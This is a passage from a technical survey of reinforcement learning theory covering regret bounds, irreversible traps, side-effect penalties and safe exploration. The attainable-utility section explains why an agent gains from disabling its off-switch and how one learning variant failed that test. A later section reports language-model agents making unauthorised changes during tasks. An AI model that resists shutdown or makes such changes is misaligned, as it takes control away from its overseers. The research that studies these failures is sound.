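| 0.1 | 1,015 | 102 |
| 0.4 | 41 | 16 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The mildest mistake causes the largest total loss, because the learner must try it many times to learn that it is a mistake. When the gap is 5, no reward between 0 and 1 could make up for the jam, so the learner has no reason to try the action. In a worst-case bound, by contrast, the largest loss dominates.

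*Sharp Gap-Dependent Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (2025) describes a similar advantage in episodic tasks. With enough episodes, gap-dependent regret grows much more slowly than the usual worst-case bounds, which grow with the square root of the number of episodes.

However, K(M) is difficult to use as a measure of an actual environment. Boone and Maillard prove that computing it is Σ₂ᵖ-hard in general, so it is believed to be harder than NP-complete problems. It can also jump when a reward changes slightly. In one of Boone's examples, K(M) is about 1.1 when two ways of behaving are exactly tied, but about 500 when one is better by 0.001. Boone's algorithm handles this by treating nearly optimal actions as optimal until the data show otherwise.

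The leading term also leaves out some of the reward lost to travel. Suppose an agent can earn an average of 0.5 per step by staying in either of two rooms, and earns 0 whenever it changes rooms. If the learner is told in advance that no policy, including constant switching, can beat staying in the better room, K(M) is 0 when the rooms are tied. Yet a consistent learner has to keep returning to both rooms in case one is slightly better. UCRL2 changes rooms on the order of log T times, which is too often to achieve the optimal rate. Boone's algorithm changes rooms only when it has visited the other one much less often, so the reward it loses to travel grows more slowly than log T, though it still loses more on a long journey than on a short one.

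The bias span also appears in other refined bounds. Zamir and colleagues prove a regret bound whose main term shrinks as the environment becomes more predictable. For a learner that knows the span, the remaining term is of order sp(h\*)·S²A, and they show that its dependence on the span and on A cannot be improved. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies learners that choose between several processes without seeing their states. Logarithmic regret is possible if the learner has an upper limit on the largest bias span, but otherwise its regret must grow faster than log T.

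The asymptotic bound's most serious omission is the loss from mistakes that the learner makes only a few times. In the original machine, careful handling already earns the highest possible reward, so there are no rival models to rule out and K(M) is 0, however slow the repair. If repair succeeds with probability one in a million, a learner that tries the reckless action once loses a million units on average. The bound leaves out this loss because it does not grow with T, even though log T is only about 28 when T is a trillion.

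## Using the quantities to measure side effects

The bias span, the gain gap and the action gap measure lost reward, so they register damage only if the reward function covers it. A side effect is a change that the agent's reward function does not cover. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes loses no reward by breaking a vase on the way. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect more narrowly, as a disruption of the environment that is unnecessary for the agent's objective. This excludes breaking eggs when a robot has to do so to make an omelette.

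### A vase and a match

Suppose the robot carries boxes past a vase, which is either Intact or Broken. While the vase is Intact, the robot can walk around it or walk through it and break it. The robot gets a reward of 1 per step regardless of its action or the vase's state, and nobody can mend the vase once it is Broken.

The optimal gain is 1 from both states, and neither state has an advantage over the other, so the bias span is 0. Walking through the vase has a gain gap and an action gap of 0. The maximum expected hitting cost, κ, is also 0, because the robot earns the maximum reward at every step even though it never gets back to Intact. The diameter is infinite because no policy leads from Broken to Intact.

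D is also infinite if we replace the vase with a match, since a burnt match cannot be restored either. The diameter shows that something in the environment is irreversible, but not whether it matters. It also depends on the environment, not on what the robot did, so it is infinite even if the robot never touches the vase.

No formula that uses only the transitions and the task reward can show that breaking a vase is worse than burning a match. In a room with an intact vase and an unused match, the robot can break the vase, burn the match, do both or do neither, which gives four states. Swapping the labels "vase" and "match" leaves the model unchanged, so any such formula must give both changes the same severity. The information that the vase matters more has to come from outside the model.

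### The diameter as a worst case over goals

That information could be about what people will want from the agent later. A broken vase causes a loss if the robot's next task is to put flowers in it. If we don't know the next task, we can consider the worst case, and a short derivation shows that the most the agent could lose is the diameter.

Take an environment with a finite diameter where every state has an action that keeps the agent there with certainty. Then

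max over all reward functions r in [0,1] of sp(h\*ᵣ) = D,

where h\*ᵣ is the optimal bias when the reward function is r.

Half of this is already familiar. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bias span never exceeds the diameter, as Bartlett and Tewari's inequality shows. For the other half, we need one reward function whose span reaches D. Let g be the destination of the longest journey. Give the agent a reward of 1 for staying at g and 0 for everything else. Its best policy is to travel to g and stay, so ρ\* = 1. The optimality equation for every other state is

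1 + h\*(s) = max over a of Σ p(s'|s,a) h\*(s').

If we set h\*(g) to 0 and write τ(s) for −h\*(s), this becomes

τ(s) = min over a of [ 1 + Σ p(s'|s,a) τ(s') ],

which is the equation for the shortest expected travel time to g. The bias span is therefore the longest of these times, which is D.

So the bias span is the most an agent can lose from a bad starting state for one known goal, and the diameter is the most it can lose for any goal. In the storeroom example, if the agent could stay in the storeroom and its next task were to do so, an agent that started with a Jammed machine would lose 1,010 units, the full diameter, compared with one that was already there. The diameter seemed misleading earlier because the agent had no reason to visit the storeroom.

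The result requires an action that stays put only at the destination of the longest journey, so it covers the original machine, where a careful agent can remain in Working. Without such an action, the diameter and the largest possible bias span can differ. For example, if an agent has to move around a ring of eight states in one direction, one state per step, the diameter is 7, but no reward function between 0 and 1 gives a bias span above 2.

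The same reasoning applies to a single change. If an agent ends up in s' instead of s, the most it can lose, over all goals, is the shortest expected travel time from s' back to s. It loses this much when its goal is to be in s. The travel time is 10 steps for a jam and infinite for the vase and the match. If the goal is to keep the vase intact, the gain is 1 from Intact and 0 from Broken, so walking through the vase has a gain gap of 1.

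### Relative reachability

As a penalty, the worst case over goals is too blunt, because almost any irreversible change rules out some goal completely. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, take an average over goals instead. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies π of E[ γᴺ ],

where N is the number of steps from x to y under π. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already in y and 0 if it can never get there. With γ = 1 it is the highest probability of ever arriving.

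They then compare the current state s_t with a baseline state s'_t, which represents how things would be without the agent's interference:

d(s_t; s'_t) = (1/S) · Σ over all states y of max( R(s'_t; y) − R(s_t; y), 0 ).

At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β·d, where d is the average loss of reachability. The designer chooses β so that the penalty outweighs the small gain from a shortcut that breaks a vase, but not the large reward for making an omelette.

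With γ = 1, an agent with an intact vase can reach both states, but an agent with a broken one can reach only one, so the penalty is 0.5.

Earlier methods penalised the agent only for losing access to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues object that this penalty is the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. They use a grid world where the agent has to push a box out of its way. Pushing the box down wedges it in a corner. Pushing it right leaves it movable, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box and cannot restore the exact starting arrangement. Both moves therefore get the maximum penalty under the earlier methods. Relative reachability penalises the corner move more because it makes more states unreachable.

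The penalty, however, grows more slowly as the damage increases. If each vase is either intact or broken, breaking k vases leaves a fraction 1/2ᵏ of the states reachable, so the penalty is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. This is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. Breaking a hundred vases therefore incurs only about twice the penalty of breaking one, and the penalty gives a robot that has already broken ten almost no reason to spare an eleventh.

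Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, later gave a reason for averaging. They suppose that the agent's second task in the same environment will be to reach a randomly drawn goal state, and they reward it for remaining able to do so. In deterministic environments, adding a baseline to this reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability. Rewarding plain reversibility is the special case where the only possible second task is to return to the starting state.

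### What would have happened anyway

A vase may break because the robot walks into it or because a cat knocks it over. Both cases can have the same starting and final states, so comparing those states cannot show whether the robot is responsible. That information has to come from the baseline, and the 2018 paper considers three choices of baseline.

**The starting-state baseline** compares the current state with the one in which the agent began. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent passes the belt on its way to a goal and can take the dish off without losing any reward. With relative reachability and this baseline, the agent takes the dish, because once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can no longer reach the states that contain it. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior interference.

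With the **inaction** baseline, the agent compares the present with what would have happened if it had done nothing from the beginning. It leaves the sushi alone because the person would have eaten it anyway. In another test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. With discounted reachability, the agent collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. It does this, which is called offsetting, because the vase breaks in the baseline.

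**Stepwise inaction** compares the agent's last action with doing nothing for that one step. Each action counts only once, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. To detect delayed damage, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on a belt, the method also has to simulate what happens if the agent does nothing after the action.

Relative reachability with stepwise inaction passed the sushi, vase and box tests in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, which reports results averaged over 20 random seeds. However, the researchers tuned β, the weight of the penalty, separately for each environment, using a performance score hidden from the agent. The tests therefore show that a suitable penalty exists, but they don't show that a designer could choose its weight without knowing which side effects to expect.

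In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues found a problem with the stepwise inaction baseline. Suppose an agent has to open a door to go to the store, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent gets a penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing with inaction from the beginning gives the agent a reason to close it, and the 2020 paper recommends that baseline.

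Doing nothing can also be a poor default. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent is driving along a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but someone would have to define the right default for each task.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the goal states with a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, Rₙ. For each one, Qᵢ(s,a) is the discounted reward from taking action a in state s and then pursuing Rᵢ optimally. If ∅ is the action of doing nothing, the penalty is

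penalty(s,a) = Σ over i of |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|,

and the agent maximises

r(s,a) − λ · penalty(s,a) / Σ over i of Qᵢ(s,∅).

The division makes the penalty a share of what the agent could achieve by doing nothing for a step, and λ sets its weight.

The diameter limits each term of the penalty if the auxiliary reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the state. Both actions then give the same immediate reward, so the difference between them comes from the next state:

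Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅) = γ · [ Σ p(s'|s,a) Vᵢ(s') − Σ p(s'|s,∅) Vᵢ(s') ],

where Vᵢ is the optimal discounted value for Rᵢ. By the same travel argument as for UCRL2, no two values differ by more than D. Therefore

|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)| ≤ γD.

If the reward also depended on the action, the limit would be 1 + γD.

Suppose the auxiliary goal for the machine gives a reward of 1 per step in Working, and doing nothing leaves a Working machine as it is. With γ = 0.996, the penalty for the reckless action is 9.6, just under the limit of 9.96. The limit for the vase is infinite, but if the auxiliary goal is an intact vase, discounting keeps the penalty at 249. After the division, the penalty is 0.04 for the jam and nearly 1 for the broken vase.

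Turner and colleagues tested several versions in five grid worlds. The agent should not push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person.

| Method | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
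| Same, starting-state baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Same, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Same, penalty on decreases only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The penalty covers increases as well as decreases because of the off-switch. An agent that avoids shutdown can pursue almost any goal better than one that is off, so a penalty on decreases alone gives it no reason to accept shutdown. However, the 2018 paper notes that penalising increases also discourages changes people would welcome.

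Turner and colleagues credit their method's success mainly to the baseline and the use of absolute changes, and expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same choices. The versions in the table also plan ahead with a perfect model of the environment. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test. If shutdown comes two steps later, an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step. Disabling the switch immediately therefore gets a penalty of only 1 for an auxiliary reward that gives 1 per step for staying on. The penalty would be 250 if the comparison were with actual shutdown.

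The auxiliary rewards in these tests were random, and five were enough to prevent the side effect in the crate environment. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later used a single random reward in large environments based on Conway's Game of Life. The proposed explanation is that many goals depend on the same things, so protecting a few of them protects others. But each of the five grid worlds has only one side effect to avoid, so success in them doesn't show that random goals can be used to distinguish a serious side effect from a trivial one, and the symmetry between the vase and the match shows that on average they cannot.

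Using random goals also penalises the agent for completing its task. In the five grid worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the agent loses the ability to pursue any auxiliary reward. It receives the largest possible penalty for such a loss, and with λ above 1 it never finishes its task.

### Four cases compared

The table shows the measures for four changes, each modelled with two states. The first two are the vase and the match. In the third, the robot breaks a vase that it can mend with probability 0.001 per step. In the fourth, the robot leaves the sushi alone and the person eats it. The last row is the average over many random goals with γ = 0.996, before multiplication by λ.

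| Measure | Broken vase | Burnt match | Slow but complete repair | Sushi eaten anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias span for the task reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diameter | Infinite | Infinite | 1,000 | Infinite |
| Relative reachability, starting state, γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Relative reachability, inaction, γ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Relative reachability, inaction, γ = 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |
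| Attainable utility, stepwise inaction | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0 |

Whether the slow repair counts as damage depends on the discount factor. Without discounting, the delay does not affect relative reachability because the repair is certain to succeed eventually. With γ = 0.99, a repair that takes 1,000 steps on average is nearly as bad as no repair. Similarly, whether a state is a quasi-trap depends on the horizon.

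The sushi column shows why a measure needs a baseline. Neither the diameter nor the bias span compares what the agent caused with what would have happened otherwise.

The first two columns are equal in every row, which shows why a measure also needs weights. The 2018 paper describes a general form that makes room for them:

Σ over x of wₓ · f( Vₓ(s'_t) − Vₓ(s_t) ).

Here x is a possible goal, Vₓ is how well the agent can achieve it from a given state, wₓ is the goal's weight, and f determines whether increases count as well as decreases. Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. If we instead use only two goals, an intact vase with weight 0.9 and an unused match with weight 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for breaking the vase and 0.1 for burning the match. The bias span puts all the weight on the current task, and the diameter depends only on the worst goal. The 2018 paper suggests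 learning the weights from human feedback.

### Learning what is reversible

Computing relative reachability exactly requires the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical outside small grid worlds. Several methods instead learn from recorded behaviour which changes tend to last.

*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) describes a method from Google that uses the order of events to detect irreversible changes. A neural network takes two observations from the same run and predicts which came first. When a glass falls off a table and shatters, the intact glass always comes first, but when a rubber ball falls and bounces back, either position may come first. If the network predicts the order with high confidence, the method treats the change as irreversible and either penalizes the agent or makes it choose another action.

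The choice between penalising and blocking irreversible actions matters in Sokoban, a puzzle game where the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck against walls. Only about 1 percent of actions are irreversible, but blocking them all would make about half the levels unsolvable. An agent with a penalty got stuck less often than the same agent without it, and still solved virtually all levels. Blocking worked well for balancing a pole on a cart. With a well-chosen threshold, even an agent that otherwise acted at random kept the pole up for all 50,000 steps.

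The order of events is only a proxy for reversibility, because it depends on what the agent happened to do. If the agent never tries to repair a machine, Jammed always comes after Working, however easy the repair is. Shaik and Venkataraman also point out that once an object lies out of reach on the floor, successive observations are identical, so their order doesn't show whether the object is stuck for good or just at rest.

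*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) estimates reversibility more directly, by recording how often the agent returns to its previous state within K steps of an action. If the agent always tries to repair a jam, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of success within K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With p = 0.001 and K = 100 this is 0.095, so the estimate is low even though the agent would eventually repair the jam. The agent gets a penalty for actions with a low estimate. A separate rollback mechanism returns the agent to its previous state when an outcome is much worse than expected.

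Rollback accounts for all the benefit. In a grid world with a cliff, ordinary Q-learning had an average total reward of −400 per episode and 2.2 falls. Rollback alone raised the reward to −175 and almost eliminated falls. The reversibility penalty alone gave a reward of −428, slightly worse than ordinary Q-learning, and it also did slightly worse in a taxi game. These are weak tests of reversibility, though, because a fall from the cliff loses the agent 100 points but returns it to the start, so the harm is lost reward and not a permanent change. Rollback also assumes that the previous state can be restored, which is impossible once a vase is broken.

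In *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (November 2026), Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues train a network to estimate the travel time from one camera image to another, a quantity close to the travel times behind the diameter. The estimate can differ by direction, and they show why it must with the example of an agent that falls through ice in one step. A symmetric estimate would also give one step for climbing out, so the fall could add at most one step to the estimated time of any journey.

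The training needs neither rewards nor labelled failures. It raises the estimated times between random images while keeping the time between consecutive images at no more than one step. No recorded run leads out of the ice, so nothing keeps the estimate for that journey low. The planner then averages over possible outcomes. If a route across the ice takes 10 steps when it succeeds but has a 50 percent chance of taking up the whole 50-step episode, its expected time is 30 steps, so a safe detour of 20 steps is better. The method had the highest average success rate on nine simulated tasks. But like the order of events, it cannot distinguish an impossible journey from one that nobody attempted in the data.

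Even an accurate prediction of an irreversible outcome may come too late to prevent it. Shaik and Venkataraman trained a network to recognise when an object was about to fall off a table for good. In one of their hardest settings, it ranked an unrecoverable case above a recoverable one about 98 percent of the time. Yet 95 percent of runs ended with the object out of reach, with or without a safety mechanism based on these predictions. Perfect knowledge of which states were recoverable did not help either, because the robot arm could not get in front of the sliding object.

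### Side effects of software agents

In 2026, several groups built tests for side effects of language-model agents that use email, files and databases. In most of these tests, people specify the baseline and the weights rather than deriving them from a model of the environment.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) specifies in advance which changes each task permits and counts every other change as collateral damage. For example, an agent may be allowed to reply to a customer but not to comment on a related internal ticket. Across 2,211 runs with 11 language models, 15.2 percent included at least one unauthorised change, as did 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved their goal. Much of this collateral damage came from ambiguous requests, where the agent was supposed to ask before changing anything. On the other tasks, the rate among successful runs was 4.1 percent. The test does not measure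 severity, so a stray comment counts as much as a cancelled series of meetings.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) compares an agent's final database with the starting one, ignoring columns that change by themselves over time. Each task has its own severity classes, and prices in dollars where the database contains amounts of money. These correspond to the weights in the general formula, but someone has to write them for every task.

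These schemes do not equate severity with reversibility. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades actions by whether the environment offers a way to undo them, whether they affect other people, and whether they give someone lasting access. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) separates reversibility from severity because an action can do serious harm before anyone reverses it. It sorts 536 software tools into five classes, from read-only calls to actions such as sending content to outsiders, which deleting the message cannot undo. Assigning the classes still requires judgement. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched the original draft.

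The file experiments show the baseline problem in an everyday setting. An agent edits a file, a colleague makes further changes, and someone then wants to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy, which corresponds to the starting-state baseline, brings back the original file exactly but erases the colleague's work. A merge that removes only the agent's edit comes closer to the inaction baseline, which is the file as it would be if the agent had never edited it. In the experiments, the merge kept the colleague's work when the agent and the colleague had changed separate paragraphs, but it left overlapping changes unresolved.

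## Learning when some mistakes are permanent

The regret guarantees in earlier sections assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Without that assumption, no learner can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T, as a small example proves.

An agent stands in a hallway with two identical doors. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other to a room that gives 0. Neither room has an exit, and the step through a door already gives the reward of the room behind it. The good room is on the left in one possible world and on the right in the other.

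Until the agent goes through a door, it sees the same things in both worlds, so it goes left with the same probability q in both. Its expected regret is (1 − q)T if the good room is on the left and qT if it is on the right. These add up to T, so at least one is T/2 or more. In the worst case, the agent can do no better than toss a coin, which has expected regret T/2 in either world.

Waiting does not help, even if the hallway gives a reward of 0.5 per step. An agent that waits k steps before picking a door earns 0.5k in each world while it waits, then T − k in one world and 0 in the other. Its two totals add up to T however long it waits, so its two regrets also add up to T.

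Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Kosoy makes the same argument with an environment like the irreparable machine, where the agent does not know which of its two actions is the careful one.

The bias span is 0 in both worlds, so no formula in S, A and the span can limit regret when there are traps. Partial information reduces the loss, but the loss still grows in proportion to T. If a sign points to the good room with probability 0.99, an agent that follows it still loses 0.01T on average. For regret to grow more slowly than T, the chance of picking the wrong door has to approach zero as T grows.

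### Why optimism does badly

UCRL2's optimism is a sensible way to learn when there are no traps, because an agent that overestimated an action can correct its estimate and return to a better state. An agent that has entered a trap can't return, even after it corrects its estimate.

Suppose the hallway gives 0.9 per step and has a single door that the agent has never tried. UCRL2 has no data about the door, so one of its plausible models has a reward of 1 per step behind it. Once the agent has enough data to rule out a reward of 1 in the hallway, it goes through the door. It can gain at most 0.1 per step and may lose 0.9 per step forever, so the door is worth trying only if the chance of a good room is above 90 percent. UCRL2 does not take this chance into account.

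Random exploration has the same defect. Kosoy points out that algorithms which keep trying random actions eventually enter every trap they come across.

### TUCRL and states that the agent cannot enter

Optimism can also make UCRL2 search forever for states it cannot reach. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* presents a remedy, truncated upper-confidence reinforcement learning (TUCRL).

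TUCRL is optimistic that an action could lead to an unvisited state only if it has rarely tried that action. At the start of an episode at step t, it counts how often it has taken each action in each state. If the count is above about √(t/(SA)), TUCRL sets the probability of moving from that state to any unvisited state under that action to zero. Otherwise it keeps the optimistic estimate.

The machine with the extra state Boxed has S = 3 and A = 2, and in this example the agent starts with the machine out of its box. At step 6 million the threshold is 1,000 tries, so TUCRL treats any action it has taken more often than that as unable to lead to Boxed. The threshold rises with t, reaching 10,000 at step 600 million, when TUCRL again treats an action with 5,000 tries as possibly leading to Boxed. This prevents TUCRL from permanently ruling out a state that is merely hard to reach. TUCRL spends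 at most 2(√(S_C·A·T) + S_C·A) steps on rarely tried actions, where S_C is the number of states in the communicating part. For the machine, this is about 9,800 of the first 6 million steps.

Dropping a transition could make the agent too pessimistic if the transition really exists. The proof deals with this by showing that, after an initial period, one of two things is true. Either all the unvisited states are out of reach, so dropping them does no harm, or some rarely tried action still has an optimistic chance of leading to one. In that case the agent assumes the maximum reward there and remains optimistic. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of TUCRL is of order

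D_C·√(Γ_C·S_C·A·T·log(SAT/δ)) + D_C²·S³·A·log²(SAT/δ).

Here D_C is the diameter of the communicating part alone, and Γ_C is the largest number of states in that part that a single action can lead to. For the machine with Boxed, D is infinite but D_C is 10.

The researchers also tested TUCRL on a taxi simulation with 500 states, 100 of which are unreachable because the designers listed every combination of taxi position, passenger position and destination. UCRL2's regret grew in proportion to T, while TUCRL learned to perform well. With the unreachable states removed, the two algorithms performed similarly.

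TUCRL handles states that the agent cannot enter, but it offers no protection against traps, which the agent can enter but cannot leave. Its theorem assumes that the agent can get back to its starting state from every state it can reach. The two-door problem violates this assumption, and so does an irreparable machine that starts in Working. An irreparable machine that starts in Jammed satisfies it, but only because the agent is already in the trap.

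Even with this assumption, an agent that does not know which states are reachable loses reward by searching. The paper proves this with the two worlds from the section on estimation, where the agent can stay and get 0.5 per step or search for a state that gives 1 per step. Here each attempt to leave succeeds with probability ε. If ε is 0, each attempt loses 0.5 units, so an agent whose regret is at most log T can make only about 2·log T attempts in T steps. But if ε is 0.01, the agent needs about 100 attempts to find the better state, which would take e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, steps at that rate. An agent that makes √T attempts needs only about 10,000 steps. No algorithm can therefore guarantee logarithmic regret when the better state is unreachable and also find that state within a reasonable time when it is reachable, and TUCRL gives up the logarithmic regret.

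### Recoverability as an assumption

Leike and colleagues assume recoverability, in the sense described in the first section, for environments that need not be MDPs and where the agent may see only part of the state. Let V\*(t) be the highest discounted reward still available to the agent at step t, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It depends on what has happened so far, and hence on the policy the agent has followed. The environment is recoverable if the largest value, over all policies π, of

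| E[V\*(t) after following the optimal policy] − E[V\*(t) after following π] |

goes to zero as t → ∞.

Under this assumption, a weak guarantee implies a strong one. An agent is asymptotically optimal in mean if the expected difference between its value and the best value available from its own position goes to zero. Even an agent in a trap can satisfy this, as the first section noted. Leike and colleagues proved that in a recoverable environment, any such agent's regret grows more slowly than T. One example is an agent that uses Thompson sampling, repeatedly drawing an environment at random from its current beliefs and acting optimally for it for a while.

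The theorem also requires the discount weights to be positive and decrease over time, and the horizon to grow more slowly than t. Weighting the reward at step t by e^(−√t)/√t meets these conditions. The horizon that covers 99 percent of the remaining weight is then about 940 steps at step 10,000 and 9,200 steps at step one million. Without recoverability, even the policy that maximises discounted reward can have regret proportional to T. For example, an agent with γ = 0.99 accepts the gamble from the section on permanent mistakes and ends up with a reward of 0 forever.

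In a finite MDP where the agent sees the state and the horizon grows without limit, the environment is recoverable exactly when the agent cannot get from its starting state to any action with a gain gap. As the horizon grows, the scaled value of each state approaches its optimal gain. The expected optimal gain stays constant as long as the agent takes actions without a gain gap, and falls permanently when it takes one with a gap.

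| Environment | Diameter | Bias span | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine with p = 0.1 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Machine with p = one in a billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | Yes |
| Reckless action swaps the machine for an equally good one | Infinite | 0 | Yes |
| Irreparable machine, starts in Working | Infinite | 0 | No |
| Irreparable machine, starts in Jammed | Infinite | 0 | Yes |

Recoverability therefore distinguishes the trap from the harmless swap, while the diameter and the bias span do not. But it does not distinguish an ordinary jam from a quasi-trap, so the regret theorem gives no rate. The bias span gives a rate in weakly communicating environments, where the scaled values of any two states differ by at most 2(1 − γ)·sp(h\*). To reduce this bound to 0.02, the agent needs a horizon 1/(1 − γ) of 1,000 steps for the machine with p = 0.1, and 100 billion steps for the machine with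 p = one in a billion.

### Regret along the agent's own path

Instead of ruling out traps, we can change what counts as regret. The γ-regret from the first section compares each reward with the best that the agent could expect from its current state:

Σ over t of [ (1 − γ)·V\*γ(s_t) − r_t ].

An agent that picks the wrong door has a γ-regret of only 1, although its ordinary regret is T.

Learning is possible by this standard even in environments with traps. Zamir and colleagues cite earlier algorithms whose γ-regret is of order √(SAT/(1 − γ)) in any finite MDP, up to logarithmic factors. The γ-regret of their own algorithm, FOCUS, hardly grows with T if the environment is deterministic.

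They also show when low γ-regret is good enough. In a weakly communicating environment,

regret ≤ (1 − γ)·sp(V\*γ)·T + γ-regret.

With γ = 1 − 1/T, the first term is at most twice the bias span, so an algorithm with low γ-regret also has low ordinary regret. The two-door problem is not weakly communicating, and the values of its two rooms differ by 1/(1 − γ), which equals T. The first term would then also be T, and γ-regret leaves out this loss.

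Kosoy describes a similar standard in episodic learning. In each episode, the agent is compared with one that behaved the same way in all earlier episodes and acts optimally only in the current one. If the agent entered a trap in an earlier episode, both are in it, so the trap no longer counts against the agent.

Standards of this kind can drive agents into traps, not just overlook them. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved this for an agent whose value is certain to approach the best available from its own position, whichever computable environment it is in. They also assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then any given event either happens eventually or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities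 to bring it about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or so incapacitated that it could not destroy itself.

To see why, suppose the agent stopped trying some dangerous plan after n attempts, although opportunities kept arising. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward forever after attempt n + 1. The agent has to do well in that environment too, so it cannot stop. If each attempt has a 1-in-1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 5,000 attempts is about 0.7 percent.

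The argument depends on requiring the agent to do well in every computable environment, however far-fetched. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tested it. A Bayesian agent can also decide that an experiment is no longer worth trying. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent can safely earn 0.5 per step or try an action that may start to give 1 per step at some unknown time. After a failed attempt at step 100, another attempt has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying. This is sensible, although it means the agent is not asymptotically optimal.

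### An expanding safety envelope

A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, a probability for each environment it might be in. Kosoy calls a prior learnable if some algorithm's average regret per step goes to zero as the horizon grows. A prior that gives equal probability to the two door worlds is not learnable, because every agent loses T/2 on average. The agent can still maximise its expected reward given its beliefs, but Kosoy notes that computing how is NP-hard in the number of states and hypotheses, so probably no fast method works in all cases.

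Some priors with traps are learnable because the agent can study the danger safely. Suppose the hallway has a clouded window, and each look takes a step, gives no reward and points to the good room with probability 0.6. With T equal to one million, the agent can look 691 times and then choose the door that most looks favoured. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, the chance of error is at most one in a million. The agent's expected regret is therefore at most about 692, compared with 500,000 without the window.

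Kosoy's proposal, the expanding safety envelope, generalises this strategy. Each hypothesis comes with a list of actions that would be safe if it were true, in that they have no gain gap. For every state, the list includes at least one action that is optimal in the long run. The agent begins with the actions that are safe under all hypotheses and takes them at random until it knows their effects. This rules out some hypotheses, and more actions may then be safe under all those that remain. The agent adds these actions and repeats. In the hallway, it starts with only looking and later adds one of the doors.

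Kosoy would treat quasi-traps the same way, so over a short period the agent would avoid a jam that is very slow to repair as if it were permanent. The agent would be optimistic only where it can find out that it is wrong without losing much reward, and pessimistic elsewhere. The hope is that regret would then depend on how common serious mistakes are, rather than on the single worst one.

| Claim | Status |
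|---|---|
| Some priors with traps are not learnable | Proved by the two-door argument |
| Computing the Bayes-optimal action is NP-hard | Stated by Kosoy without a proof |
| Checking whether a prior is learnable is NP-hard | Stated by Kosoy without a proof |
| A computer can quickly check whether the envelope will grow enough | Kosoy sketches an argument |
| The envelope leads to good regret bounds | Open question |
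| Treating costly mistakes as quasi-traps leads to stronger regret bounds | Proposal |

The envelope also needs a source for its lists of safe actions. In the original two-door problem, the agent learns nothing from any action that is safe under both hypotheses, so the envelope never grows.

### Learning from an adviser

A person who knows which door is safe can supply the missing information. Kosoy studies an agent that can delegate a step to an adviser, who acts in its place while it watches. In every state, the adviser must never take an action with a gain gap, and must with probability greater than ε take an action that is optimal in the long run. In the two-door problem, one delegation is enough, because the adviser has to choose the good room.

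The agent considers N hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's habits. It draws one at random according to its beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers credible, the adviser would ever take that action. If so, the action is safe, provided the true hypothesis is among them. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser. It discards hypotheses when their probability becomes too low.

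For γ close enough to 1, Kosoy proved that the regret per step, averaged with discounting, is at most a constant times

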